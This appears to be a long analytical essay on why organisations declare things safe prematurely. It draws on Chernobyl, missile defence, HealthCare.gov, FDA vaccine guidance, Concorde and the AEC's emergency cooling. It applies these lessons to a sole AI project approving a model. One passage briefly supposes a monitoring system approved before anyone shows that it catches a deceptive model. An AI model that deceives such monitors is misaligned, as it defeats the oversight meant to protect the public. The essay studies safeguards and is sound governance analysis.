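A nuclear reactor needs electricity to pump its cooling water. If the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine lost its outside supply, emergency diesel generators would take over, but they needed time to start. The designers planned to use the power that the turbine still generated as it slowed down to run the pumps until then. According to a Soviet commission whose findings appear in *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report for the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, the fourth reactor went into service in December 1983 without a test of this "run-down". The engineers had good reason to want a test, because when they tried the idea on the third reactor in 1982, the turbine could not supply the necessary current for long enough.

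The director of the Chernobyl plant, Viktor Bryukhanov, signed a document on 31 December 1983 declaring that all the tests had succeeded. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports this from the verdict at his later trial. Without a signature that day, thousands of employees would have lost bonuses of up to three months' pay. WISE International also cites the writer Zhores Medvedev, who noted that Soviet managers commonly declared projects ready on the understanding that they would fix any problems as soon as possible. These approvals were in effect conditional, but the conditions were not written down.

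Nobody outside the industry could object. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

Engineers tried the run-down again in 1984 and 1985, and on 26 April 1986 the reactor exploded during another attempt. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's inquiry, told the Politburo that nobody had completed the earlier tests and that "all attention was focused on the production of electrical power", according to meeting notes published in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986).

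The missing test did not cause the explosion by itself, and the IAEA report puts more weight on the reactor's design. Steam in the core could speed up the chain reaction, and the emergency rods could briefly add power when they dropped in from their highest position. Engineers had discovered the fault in the rods at another plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The operators also ran the test at 200 megawatts of heat, although the plan called for at least 700. The Soviet commission saw nothing wrong with the idea of the test, but blamed its planners' ignorance of how the reactor would behave.

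But the postponement probably made the run-down test more dangerous. Calculations after the accident showed that steam slowed the reaction when the reactor was new and its core was full of fresh fuel, but accelerated it once the fuel was partly used, as it was by the time of the test more than two years later.

In July 1987, a court sentenced Bryukhanov and two aides to ten years in labour camps, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Director, 2 Aides Get 10 Years in Labor Camp*. The penalty came three and a half years after the signature, whereas the bonuses had depended on signing that day.

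### American missile defence, 2002–2004

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the armed forces to deploy a defence against long-range missiles (White House, *National policy on Ballistic Missile Defense*, 2002). He described the first capabilities as "initial" and "modest" (Bush, *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative*, 2002). They were due by September 2004 (Boese, *U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance*), about two months before the next presidential election.

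The Arms Control Association reported that the announcement came less than a week after the system had failed a test, and that some Democrats questioned both the system's readiness and the administration's motives. The timing doesn't prove that the election set the date. In a press release reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the Pentagon justified the plan by citing a "near-term ballistic missile threat", so fear of an adversary may have mattered as much or more.

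The system launches an interceptor that releases a small vehicle to collide with a warhead in space. Before the order, the military had attempted eight interceptions and hit the target in five. All eight used a slower substitute rocket because the real one was not ready. The next attempt, in December 2004, failed because the interceptor did not leave the ground, so no interceptor with the real rocket had yet hit a target. The government still declared an initial capability at the end of that year, with eight interceptors in Alaska and California, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense*.

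Another interceptor failed to launch in February 2005, and the next hit came in September 2006. From the failure of December 2004 to the end of 2019, the military hit the target in 6 of 11 attempts, a slightly lower rate than before the order. The later tests were often harder, so comparing the two rates is not a fair measure of progress. Tests also exposed faults in interceptors already in their silos, where the military had to repair them.

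Defenders of the decision could reply that a doubtful defence was better than none, and that the military would learn faster with real equipment in place. Both arguments have some merit, because an interceptor that misses in a test does no harm. But a president who believes the system works might take a bigger risk in a crisis. The closest parallel in AI is the approval of a safeguard. If a project's leaders declare a new monitoring system ready before anyone has shown that it catches a deceptive model, they may then rely on it to run a more dangerous model.

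### HealthCare.gov, September 2013

HealthCare.gov is the website where people in most American states buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Coverage had to begin on 1 January 2014, and the Obama administration chose to open sales on 1 October 2013. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, was responsible for building the site, and the agency's head, Marilyn Tavenner, also had to approve the site's security. The health department's inspector general told Congress three weeks before the launch that every federal information system needs a security authorisation from a senior official before it goes into use (HHS OIG, 2013).

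The contractors could not test the site end to end until mid-September because the insurance plans had to be loaded first, according to InformationWeek's *HealthCare.gov Faced Security Risks, Feds Were Told*. On 20 September Teresa Fryer, the agency's chief information security officer, recommended refusing the authorisation. Her account comes from the House Oversight Committee, whose Republican majority opposed the law and had strong reason to publicise her objection.

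A week later two other officials, James Kerr and Henry Chao, sent Tavenner a memo recommending approval. They admitted that the security assessment was only partly complete because of "system readiness issues", Computerworld reported. The site needed so many quick fixes that it was not always available or stable enough to test, according to extracts published by CBS News. Kerr and Chao described the resulting uncertainty as a possible high risk.

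Tavenner signed the memo on 27 September, four days before the launch. Three senior technical officials also signed a page of it, according to Associated Press' *HealthCare.gov security issues surface* (2013). The authority to operate lasted six months and, according to ABC News' *Memo Warns of 'Security Risks' With Health Exchange* (2013), required a dedicated team to monitor the site and test it weekly, and a full security test within 60 to 90 days. In a letter to Tavenner published by Vote Smart (2014), critics called this an "Interim Authority to Operate" and pointed out that an official who signs an authority is supposed to certify that testing has shown that the system meets federal standards.

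Because so many people had signed, it was hard to find anyone who had weighed the risk as a whole. Chao later told investigators that he had not known about risks he would otherwise have mentioned in the memo, according to Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show* (2013). He also said that he had written little of the memo, which recommended proceeding, and that much of it was the work of Fryer, the security chief who had wanted to refuse. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, said that nobody had advised her to delay.

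Public statements also left out the conditions. On 31 October the White House press secretary, Jay Carney, said that people could trust that the technology behind their applications "has been tested and is secure", although the full test was still weeks away.

The site barely worked for its first weeks, mostly because of faults that had little to do with security. It passed its security tests in December, and Fryer then told Congress that she would recommend a new authority, according to Security Magazine. She added that the protections had prevented attacks, but GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) reported weaknesses in security and privacy. CMS kept its main promise roughly on time, and a conditional approval with a date and a named test proved much better than Bryukhanov's unwritten one. The decision still looks premature by the definition used here, because the testing fell short of the agency's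 own standard and the launch date was the obvious reason it wasn't finished.

### The vaccine guidance of October 2020

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) resisted similar pressure in 2020. President Trump repeatedly said that a COVID-19 vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. The vaccine makers were competing with one another, but the FDA had no competitor because no other body could authorise a vaccine for use in the United States.

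On 6 October the agency published guidance for companies that wanted an emergency authorisation. At least half the participants in a company's main trial had to have completed two months of follow-up after their final dose. Harmful immune reactions to vaccines usually begin within six weeks, so this left time to notice and study them.

The guidance made an authorisation before the election practically impossible. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, among the leaders, had started their main trial on 27 July and gave two doses three weeks apart. Their first volunteers could not reach the two-month mark before the middle of October, and half would not reach it until the second half of November. Trump called the rules a "political hit job".

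His staff had already held up the guidance for about two weeks. FDA officials published the criteria in papers for a meeting of the agency's outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day.

Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine worked, and they applied for authorisation on 20 November, once they had the safety data. In a trial of about 44,000 people, 162 of those who received a placebo had fallen ill, compared with 8 of those who received the vaccine. The FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December, with one abstention, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day. The White House chief of staff had reportedly told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise it that day or resign, though Hahn disputed this account. The evidence had already met the standard, so any such threat could have brought the authorisation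 forward by a few hours at most.

A faster decision would probably have saved some lives. COVID-19 killed roughly 40,000 Americans between the application and the authorisation, though most of them would have died anyway because doses were scarce and protection takes weeks to develop. The trial also could not find every harm. Doctors did not link the vaccine to a rare inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men, until 2021, after millions of people had received it.

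### Why the FDA's standard held

The FDA had behaved differently a few weeks earlier. On 23 August 2020, the day before the Republican convention and the day after Trump accused it of delay, it authorised treating COVID-19 patients with plasma from people who had recovered. No large controlled trial supported the decision, and Hahn, the FDA commissioner, exaggerated the benefit so badly at the announcement that he had to apologise. The president, the commissioner and the law were the same in both cases, so none of these can explain why the agency kept to its standard for vaccines.

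The FDA published a numerical standard for the vaccine evidence before anyone knew the results, which it had not done for plasma. Journalists could check the two-month requirement as easily as the agency could, so any exception would have been obvious. The published standard was probably the most important difference between the two cases, although regulators are also more careful with vaccines because healthy people receive them.

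The guidance did not have the force of law, and the health secretary could have overruled the FDA, but several other things would have made that harder. Peter Marks, the career official in charge of vaccines, had said in August that he would resign if the government approved a vaccine that had not been shown to work. The outside advisers would have had to discuss any weaker standard in public and on camera. The White House also needed a company to apply before it could push for approval, and on 8 September nine vaccine companies had pledged to apply only after large trials had shown that their products were safe and effective.

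The pledge suggests that competition does not always lead to haste. Each company would have gained by being first, but all stood to lose if one bad vaccine frightened people away from the rest. A vaccine also needs millions of people willing to take it, and polls that autumn showed confidence falling, so an approval the public distrusted would have helped even a president seeking re-election very little. The FDA also resisted following countries that approved vaccines sooner. Russia had approved one in August, before completing a large trial, and Britain authorised Pfizer's nine days before the United States did.

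A standard set in advance would be the easiest of these arrangements for a sole AI project to copy, and the project could file it with a legislature if secrecy prevented publication. Outside advisers would need security clearances and could not debate the results on camera. The companies' pledge would have no counterpart, because the only developer would belong to the state. A project that wanted the model only for its own research also wouldn't need public confidence. The FDA had the further advantage of not having made the vaccines, although its parent department had paid for several.

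### Deadlines that nobody remembers

These cases do not show how often a political deadline leads to a bad approval, because people remember the approvals that went wrong. One forgotten success is the data hub that HealthCare.gov depended on, which checked applicants' details against government databases and had to be ready by the same day as the website. The hub's developers finished security testing on 23 August and received authority to operate on 6 September, according to FCW's *Health care data hub gets authority to operate* (2013). The House Oversight Committee argued that officials had dismissed warnings about the website because they were obsessed with an arbitrary date. That date may well have determined the website's approval, but the same agency completed the hub's tests in time for it.

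A fair study would select approvals without regard to how they turned out, for example by taking every security authorisation that federal agencies issued in certain years. Researchers would record whether each system had a fixed launch date, which tests the original plan required and how many were complete at signing. They would compare systems of similar difficulty with and without fixed dates, because governments tend to set dates for their most ambitious projects, which might fail more often anyway. They would also need to count the harm from delays.

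Disasters are too rare to be a good measure in a study comparing approvals made with and without a deadline. If 2 per cent of approvals ended in disaster without a deadline and 4 per cent with one, researchers would need about 1,100 cases of each kind for a good chance of detecting the difference. Skipped tests are more common. If officials skipped a required test in 20 per cent of approvals without a deadline and 40 per cent with one, about 80 cases of each kind would be enough.

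The FDA's deadlines for finishing drug reviews are a close parallel to political deadlines. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. These are routine administrative deadlines with no election or presidential promise behind them, so political ones could have a stronger effect, or a weaker one if they attract more scrutiny.

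## Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

By the time assessors test a finished model, its developer has already paid for most of it. That money is a sunk cost, a term for money, time or effort that can't be recovered. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it or said about it. Either could lead a sole project to approve a doubtful model, even with no deadline and no adversary close to catching up. But almost all the research on them concerns decisions to keep spending rather than decisions to call something safe.

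### When past spending is a mistake and when it is not

Suppose that finishing a project will cost a further C and that the finished product will be worth V. Continuing is worthwhile when V is greater than C. The amount already spent, S, should not affect the decision because it is the same whether the project continues or stops. A decision-maker who lets S change the decision commits the sunk-cost error. They would finish a project that has cost $10 billion but drop one with identical prospects that has cost $10 million.

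People often suspect the sunk cost fallacy where there is none. Desai and Chulkov's *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects* models rational and irrational escalation separately for information systems projects. One sound reason to continue a project is a low cost to complete it. A project that has spent $9 billion, needs another $1 billion and will be worth $2 billion was a terrible investment, but finishing it still gains $1 billion.

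Continuing an unpromising project for a while can also be worthwhile because of what it may reveal. Suppose that six more months of work would cost $200 million and have a one in four chance of showing that the finished product would be worth $3 billion instead of nothing. If the news is good, the project spends another $1 billion and gains $2 billion. If not, it stops. The expected gain is $500 million, which exceeds the $200 million cost of the six months' work. Committing to finish regardless of the result would lose money on average.

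Engineers may also have learned something from past work that makes the next attempt cheaper or more likely to succeed. That knowledge is a reason to continue only to the extent that it will be useful, so a $5 billion failure from which nobody learned anything is no reason to continue.

### A training run that fails its safety tests

Suppose a training run has cost $5 billion, and safety tests suggest a 2 per cent chance that the model would cause a $2,000 billion disaster in full use. The project could approve the model for full use, restrict it to a few closely watched uses with a 0.1 per cent chance of the same disaster, or spend $3 billion on retraining it. Retraining has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk of full use to 0.2 per cent. If retraining fails, the project will restrict the model's use. The figures below are illustrative and in billions of dollars.

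| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Further cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 20 | 40 | 0 | −20 |
| Restrict | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Retrain | 14.4 | 3.2 | 3 | 8.2 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retraining is the best choice, and would still be if the original run had cost $5 million. The three good reasons for continuing may all apply here. The project already has the data and software, restricted use keeps open the possibility of wider use later, and the engineers know from the tests which fault to repair. But these are reasons to continue the project, not to approve the model as it stands.

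Someone who made the crudest sunk-cost error, counting the $5 billion as a fresh loss unless the model went into full use, would not approve the model either, because approval would save $5 billion but lose $20 billion. A biased reading of the tests is more dangerous. If assessors' wish to rescue the model led them to put the risk at 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the expected harm of approval would drop from $40 billion to $10 billion. Approval would then seem to gain $10 billion, more than retraining would.

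### Experiments on continuing to spend

In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as a company's finance chief. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the rest were told that someone else had chosen. The students then saw five years of good or bad results and decided how much of another $20 million to give the chosen division. After bad results, students who had made the first choice themselves gave the division about $13.1 million on average, compared with $9.4 million from the others. After good results, both groups gave it between $8 million and $9.2 million. Staw's explanation was that people responsible for a failure invest more to justify their first decision.

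In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether people who paid more for theatre tickets would use more of them. They randomly charged buyers of season tickets at a university theatre the full price of $15, or a discounted $13 or $8, and counted how many tickets 54 of them used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets each, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. This difference was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test, and there was no significant difference over the last five plays.

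In their best-known experiment, students imagined running a company that had put $10 million into an aircraft that radar could not detect. When the work was 90 per cent complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 per cent of the money to finish the project. In another version, the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed building the same kind of aircraft for $1 million. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

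Some of this difference might have been reasonable, because an aircraft that costs $1 million in total sounds inferior to one that costs $10 million. Arkes and Blumer raised the new proposal's budget to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. But that aircraft would cost ten times as much to finish as the one in the original story, so neither comparison holds both quality and remaining cost equal. Even so, it is hard to see why 85 per cent of people would pay to finish an already obsolete product.

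Knowing the theory of sunk costs doesn't seem to stop people from being swayed by them. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, where the more expensive trip was the less enjoyable one. About a third chose the more expensive trip, whether or not they had studied economics.

By 2012 researchers had studied escalation for more than 35 years and proposed many causes. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) compared these causes and the theories behind them using meta-analysis, which statistically combines separate studies. A 2015 meta-analysis found a medium-sized sunk-cost effect on average, but its size depended on many other factors. Such averages can be too high if researchers leave failed experiments unpublished.

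### Replications and the opposite mistake

Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, gave a Polish translation of the story to 365 people and found no effect of responsibility. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well. Unlike Staw's students, they did not have to justify their first choice in writing, a step that might have strengthened the students' commitment. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported Staw's findings.

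German students behaved more like Staw's. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports three experiments in which people responsible for a failed investment put €1.4 million to €2.8 million more into it, out of €20 million, than people who were not responsible for it. The gap in Staw's experiment was $3.6 million, so the effect may be real but smaller than he first reported.

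Some people also make the sunk cost error when they have something to lose. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), participants worked to earn a lottery and were then offered a better one in exchange. Most accepted, but 23 per cent kept the worse lottery. Attachment to something they already owned explained only about a third of these refusals.

The closest evidence on large organisations comes from *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), which followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. When senior executives left, the banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. The losses did not predict the departures, so the banks were probably not just dismissing executives for bad lending. But new executives have their own motive for admitting old losses, because their predecessors get the blame and later results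 look better.

People can also quit too early. Białek and colleagues point to a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, in which the same participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios but the reverse in a behavioural task. Managers make both mistakes in practice. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that innovation managers' later persistence depended on whether their earlier mistake was abandoning a promising project or continuing a failing one. An AI project that had been badly harmed by one unsafe model might scrap the next one when a few months of repair would have been enough.

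### Concorde

Britain and France agreed by treaty in November 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, at an estimated cost of £150 million to £170 million. By the time it entered service in January 1976, development had cost more than £1 billion, and inflation accounts for less than half of the increase.

The governments had at least two opportunities to stop. In the autumn of 1964 a new Labour government in Britain wanted to withdraw, but the treaty had no cancellation clause, and ministers feared that France would sue for heavy damages. In January 1973 the American airlines Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the aircraft, and most of the expected market disappeared. After another Labour government reviewed the project in 1974, the two countries agreed to finish only the 16 production aircraft already planned. Fourteen of them carried passengers, all for the two countries'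 own airlines, and the governments never recovered the cost of development.

People often call the sunk-cost error the "Concorde fallacy", but some of the reasons for continuing Concorde were sound. The damages Britain might have owed for withdrawing in 1964 were a future cost of stopping. By 1974 most of the development money had been spent, so finishing was cheap compared with the total. Ministers also had to consider employment and relations with France. These reasons are hard to separate from reluctance to admit a waste, because all of them favoured continuing.

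The treaty also removed one of the main ways a democracy ends a bad project, which is to elect a new government. Voters had replaced the government that started Concorde, but the new ministers still felt unable to stop it, even though they weren't responsible for the original choice. Allies who founded a joint AI project might deliberately make it just as hard to leave.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

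The United States stopped the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the Energy Department was building in Texas in a planned 87-kilometre ring tunnel. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate exceeded $10 billion, and the project had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 280 to 150 to end the collider's funding. The Senate voted to keep it, but in October the House refused again, by 282 to 143, and Congress set aside the remaining money to close the site. President Clinton had supported the collider but signed the bill.

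The 1992 election had brought into the House more than 100 new members who had never voted for the collider. This fits the evidence from the banks, but new members can't be the whole explanation, because the previous House had also voted against it in June 1992, before the Senate restored its funding.

Congress may also have quit too early. Europe took the lead in particle physics, and physicists at the Large Hadron Collider there found the Higgs boson in 2012. Whether that discovery and others would have been worth another $8 billion or more is still a matter of opinion.

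The collider is weak evidence that a legislature would abandon a nearly finished project, because about four-fifths of the cost had not yet been spent. A trained model that fails its tests is much more like Concorde in 1974, because nearly all the development money has been spent and the product works but lacks approval.

### What can stop a state project

A company that keeps losing money eventually goes bankrupt, and its share price usually falls first, which shows outsiders that investors have lost confidence. A state project has neither check, because a treasury can fund a failure for decades and nobody trades shares in the project. But budget votes and changes of government regularly give the decision whether to continue to people who didn't make the original choice.

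These checks would be weaker in a secret AI project, where few legislators would know what they were paying for. They are also checks on spending, so legislators could vote to fund the project for another year without asking whether its current model is safe. The vote might even make the director more likely to declare the model safe prematurely, since a director who needs the money would want to show a working model first.

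### From wasted money to a judgement about safety

Past spending can cause a premature declaration of safety only if refusing approval would expose the spending as waste. Refusal doesn't expose waste if engineers can retrain the model cheaply or if restricted use is valuable, because the money then still produces something. It is more likely to expose waste if nobody can repair the fault, or if leaders obtained the money by promising one particular system. The waste might matter more in a sole project than in a company. When one of several companies scraps a model, the country still has the others' models, but a sole project might have spent billions in public money and produced nothing of value.

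There is reasonable evidence that people dislike looking wasteful. Arkes and Blumer described a buyer who had paid $3 for one ready meal and $5 for another, identical one, but could eat only one of them. Most people had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 meal and 2 chose the $3 meal. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced two of three studies, and in one of these participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason. Leaders may also fear that stopping would damage their reputations. In experiments reported in *Staying the Course*, by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, observers entrusted 29 per cent more money to people who had escalated their commitment than to those who had not.

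Spending also seems to affect how people judge a project's prospects. Students who imagined having already paid for most of the aircraft gave it a 41 per cent chance of financial success, compared with 34 per cent among those who imagined having spent nothing. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing.

Schultze and colleagues came closer to testing how people judge evidence. Students read expert reports for and against reinvesting in a failing division, then rated each report's credibility and relevance and its author's expertise on a scale from 0 to 10. In an experiment with 164 students, those responsible for the original investment rated the reports about 0.4 points more in favour of continuing than the others did. The gap was about 0.5 points in a second experiment with 204 students. These biased ratings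 accounted for roughly a third of the extra money that the responsible students invested.

These gaps are much smaller than the fourfold misjudgement in the training example, though a director with a career at stake might be more biased than a student. Students still responded to strong arguments, investing about €1.9 million less when the reports against reinvestment were well reasoned than when they were poorly reasoned.

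The bias would also be hard for an inspector to detect. When the students could choose which reports to read, those responsible for the earlier decision asked for about as many critical reports as favourable ones. An AI project could commission a full set of hostile reviews and then find small reasons to distrust each one.

None of these experiments asked anyone to certify that something was safe, and people may behave differently when others could get hurt. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) used stories such as an adult taking two children to a film that terrifies one of them. In the largest experiment, with 181 people, high past spending raised the stated likelihood of continuing by 9.8 points out of 100 when nobody would suffer, but by only 4.3 points when somebody would. Two of the paper's three experiments found this reduction. The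 sunk-cost effect may shrink less in AI safety decisions, because the child's distress is certain and visible, while a safety test gives only a probability of harm to people the assessor will never meet. The paper also cites research linking stronger escalation to unethical business decisions, including failure to report environmental safety violations.

The nuclear industry once hoped that sunk costs would influence its regulators. Arkes and Blumer quote an executive who said in 1981 that the trick was to start building plants before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the licences there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

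Sunk costs do not always override safety checks. In November 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission halted construction of the Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio because of poor quality control, although the plant was nearly complete and had cost well over $1 billion. Its owners later converted it to burn coal. The two governments behind Concorde could not stop spending on it, but they still allowed time for more than 5,000 hours of test flights before it carried paying passengers. In both cases the people judging safety applied standards that existed before the money was spent, and at Zimmer the regulator had not paid for the plant.

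It therefore seems sensible to separate the people who judge a project from those who started it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested that advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. But independent assessors might still have some of the bias. When Arkes and Blumer set the aircraft story in somebody else's company, 37 of 58 students wanted the company to finish the obsolete aircraft, but only 2 of the 37 students asked about starting one were in favour.

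## Mission identity in organisations that both build and judge

Mission identity means that staff and leaders see building a particular thing as the reason their organisation exists. Assessors may share the builders' belief that it has to exist, even if they had no part in starting the project. Refusing to approve it can then feel like turning against the organisation, and sometimes against their own life's work.

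Mission identity is different from self-interest, though the two often go together. The director at Chernobyl signed for unfinished tests on the day when bonuses depended on his signature, and a different bonus scheme might have changed that decision. Mission identity can also affect people who gain nothing from approval, such as a scientist on a fixed salary or a retired adviser.

Mission identity also differs from an organisation's wish to survive. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 1955 to 1973, wrote in a foreword to Johnson and Schaffer's history of the laboratory that survival is the overriding concern of all organisations. He wrote that an "atomic energy" laboratory in principle goes out of business once its problems are solved or stop mattering, while a "national" one can find new problems. Oak Ridge did so by moving into environmental research.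 People who identify with the reactor itself wouldn't consider that a success.

In the first numerical example, a decision-maker who weighed only public consequences accepted a risk of up to 1 per cent. A believer who thinks the benefit is twice as large as it is, and the risk half as large, will accept a true risk of up to 4 per cent without any private reward. If refusing would feel like a personal defeat, that feeling is a private consequence and adds to the pressure. A rule on conflicts of interest would not identify this person, because they have nothing to declare.

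### Los Alamos after Germany's surrender

Many of the scientists at Los Alamos had joined to build a bomb before Germany did. According to Carr, Germany surrendered about nine hours before the rehearsal explosion of 7 May 1945. Preparations for the Trinity test continued. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up its work than between the German surrender and the use of the bomb.

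Some participants later struggled to explain why they had kept working on the atomic bomb. Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, told the BBC in 1981 that he had started because of the German danger, and that it didn't occur to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. Robert Wilson, who led a physics division, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he would like to think he would have walked away, but that the idea was not in the air. Both men were speaking more than 30 years later, after Hiroshima and a long arms race. Exhaustion may also keep people from asking such questions.

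The main rival explanation is that the Los Alamos staff saw their mission as winning the war, which Germany's defeat had not ended. The Battle of Okinawa was still being fought, and American leaders expected a great many deaths in an invasion of Japan that autumn. Priscilla McMillan, a historian who was not at Los Alamos, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in 2013 that the staff felt the bomb could win the war and worked for "an end larger than themselves".

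Leaving Los Alamos was also difficult. The site was isolated, staff could rarely take even a day trip to Santa Fe, and McMillan thinks Oppenheimer ran the laboratory in a way that kept everyone there. She could recall almost no one leaving before 1945, though she overlooked the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944.

The pace of work is poor evidence of mission identity. Carr describes 200 construction workers at the test site who worked 30 days without a break, rested briefly and then did it again. Neither they nor their employer knew what the site was for, so they can't have been devoted to building a bomb.

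Some of the scientists questioned how to use the bomb, but few seem to have asked whether to finish it. Lilli Hornig, a chemist in the explosives group, signed a petition for a demonstration of the bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lilli Hornig's Interview*. The war with Japan may well have justified finishing it, but that doesn't explain why Feynman and Wilson never checked whether their reasons still held, even six months after the Alsos mission found that Germany had no bomb. An AI project's staff could likewise argue fiercely about releasing a model and hardly discuss whether to complete it.

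### The Atomic Energy Commission and emergency cooling

In 1954, Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The AEC had no rival in either role, although the companies it licensed competed hard. General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on plants they sold at fixed prices to establish themselves in the market, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

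The AEC's five commissioners served fixed terms and didn't earn more when a utility ordered a reactor. But they believed in the technology. In a 1971 book, their chairman, Glenn Seaborg, and a co-author predicted that nuclear power would soon be cheap and abundant enough to greatly speed up development in poor countries.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because it is still radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. For years the AEC relied on the building around the reactor to hold the radioactive material if this system failed. But larger reactors produced more heat, and in 1967 an AEC task force accepted that molten fuel might break through the building. Public safety then depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a full-scale accident. A 1957 study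 had estimated that a failure of both the cooling and the building could kill 3,400 people, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor agency, reports that the AEC published the task force's report but gave no hint of the findings in its press release. It also withdrew the report's number, which made copies harder to find. The AEC's yearly spending on safety research for ordinary reactors then fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

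The White House was holding down budgets, so Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, had to choose what to cut. He protected the fast breeder, an advanced reactor designed to produce more fuel than it used. The commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC supported him. The main experiment on emergency cooling slipped from 1971 to late 1974 at the earliest, though poor management by the contractor and a change of design also delayed it.

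In late 1970, researchers in Idaho ran small tests with an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency cooling water escaped through the break that had caused the simulated accident, without reaching the core. Scientists at Oak Ridge meanwhile found that the metal tubes around the fuel could become brittle well below the 2,700°F that reactor makers considered safe. In one test, the tubes became brittle after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

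The Idaho tests showed that the AEC's prediction methods had missed something, but they didn't prove that a real system would fail, because the model had one cooling loop and real plants had two to four. Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's review, then learned that the test model was already in pieces and that there was no money to rebuild it. Eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting work were about to lose their jobs.

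The AEC kept the results from the public and at first from Congress. Two members of the oversight committee heard about the problem while visiting Idaho, and the *Washington Post* published the story in May 1971. In June the AEC issued interim standards for emergency cooling before Hanauer's group had finished its review. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons, and that it could have waited for more data if technical concerns had come first.

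This is close to a premature declaration as defined here, but mission identity was only one possible cause. Some regions were short of electricity, so delay harmed the public. Congress was about to hold hearings on slow licensing, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor. Mission identity probably had more influence earlier, when the AEC decided which questions to fund.

People's reactions also varied with their jobs. The AEC's outside advisers on reactor safety had called for more research for years. Its regulatory staff took the tests seriously but expected to resolve the problem soon, while Shaw thought people had made too much of a little data. This pattern is consistent with people being less inclined to doubt reactors the closer they were to building them. However, Walker attributes an earlier disagreement between the advisers and the regulators mostly to differing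 technical views about how much to rely on safety equipment rather than distance from cities.

### The hearings, Weinberg's removal and the split

In January 1972 the AEC opened public hearings on the standards before a board of its own employees. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor makers, 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. Ford and Kendall worked with the coalition and were among the AEC's leading critics. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages.

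They also revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the standards. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, had already warned the AEC that its limit of 2,300°F might not always prevent the tubes from becoming brittle. The final rule lowered the limit to 2,200°F, which was a real concession to the doubters, though the critics had wanted a much larger change.

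Weinberg lost his job while the hearings were under way. His growing concerns about reactor safety had put him at odds with the AEC, according to the National Academy of Engineering's memorial tribute *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2008). In 1972 Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the AEC, told him it was dismissing him, and he formally resigned in December 1973 after a year's leave. He wrote in his memoirs that Chet Holifield, a leader of the congressional committee, had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

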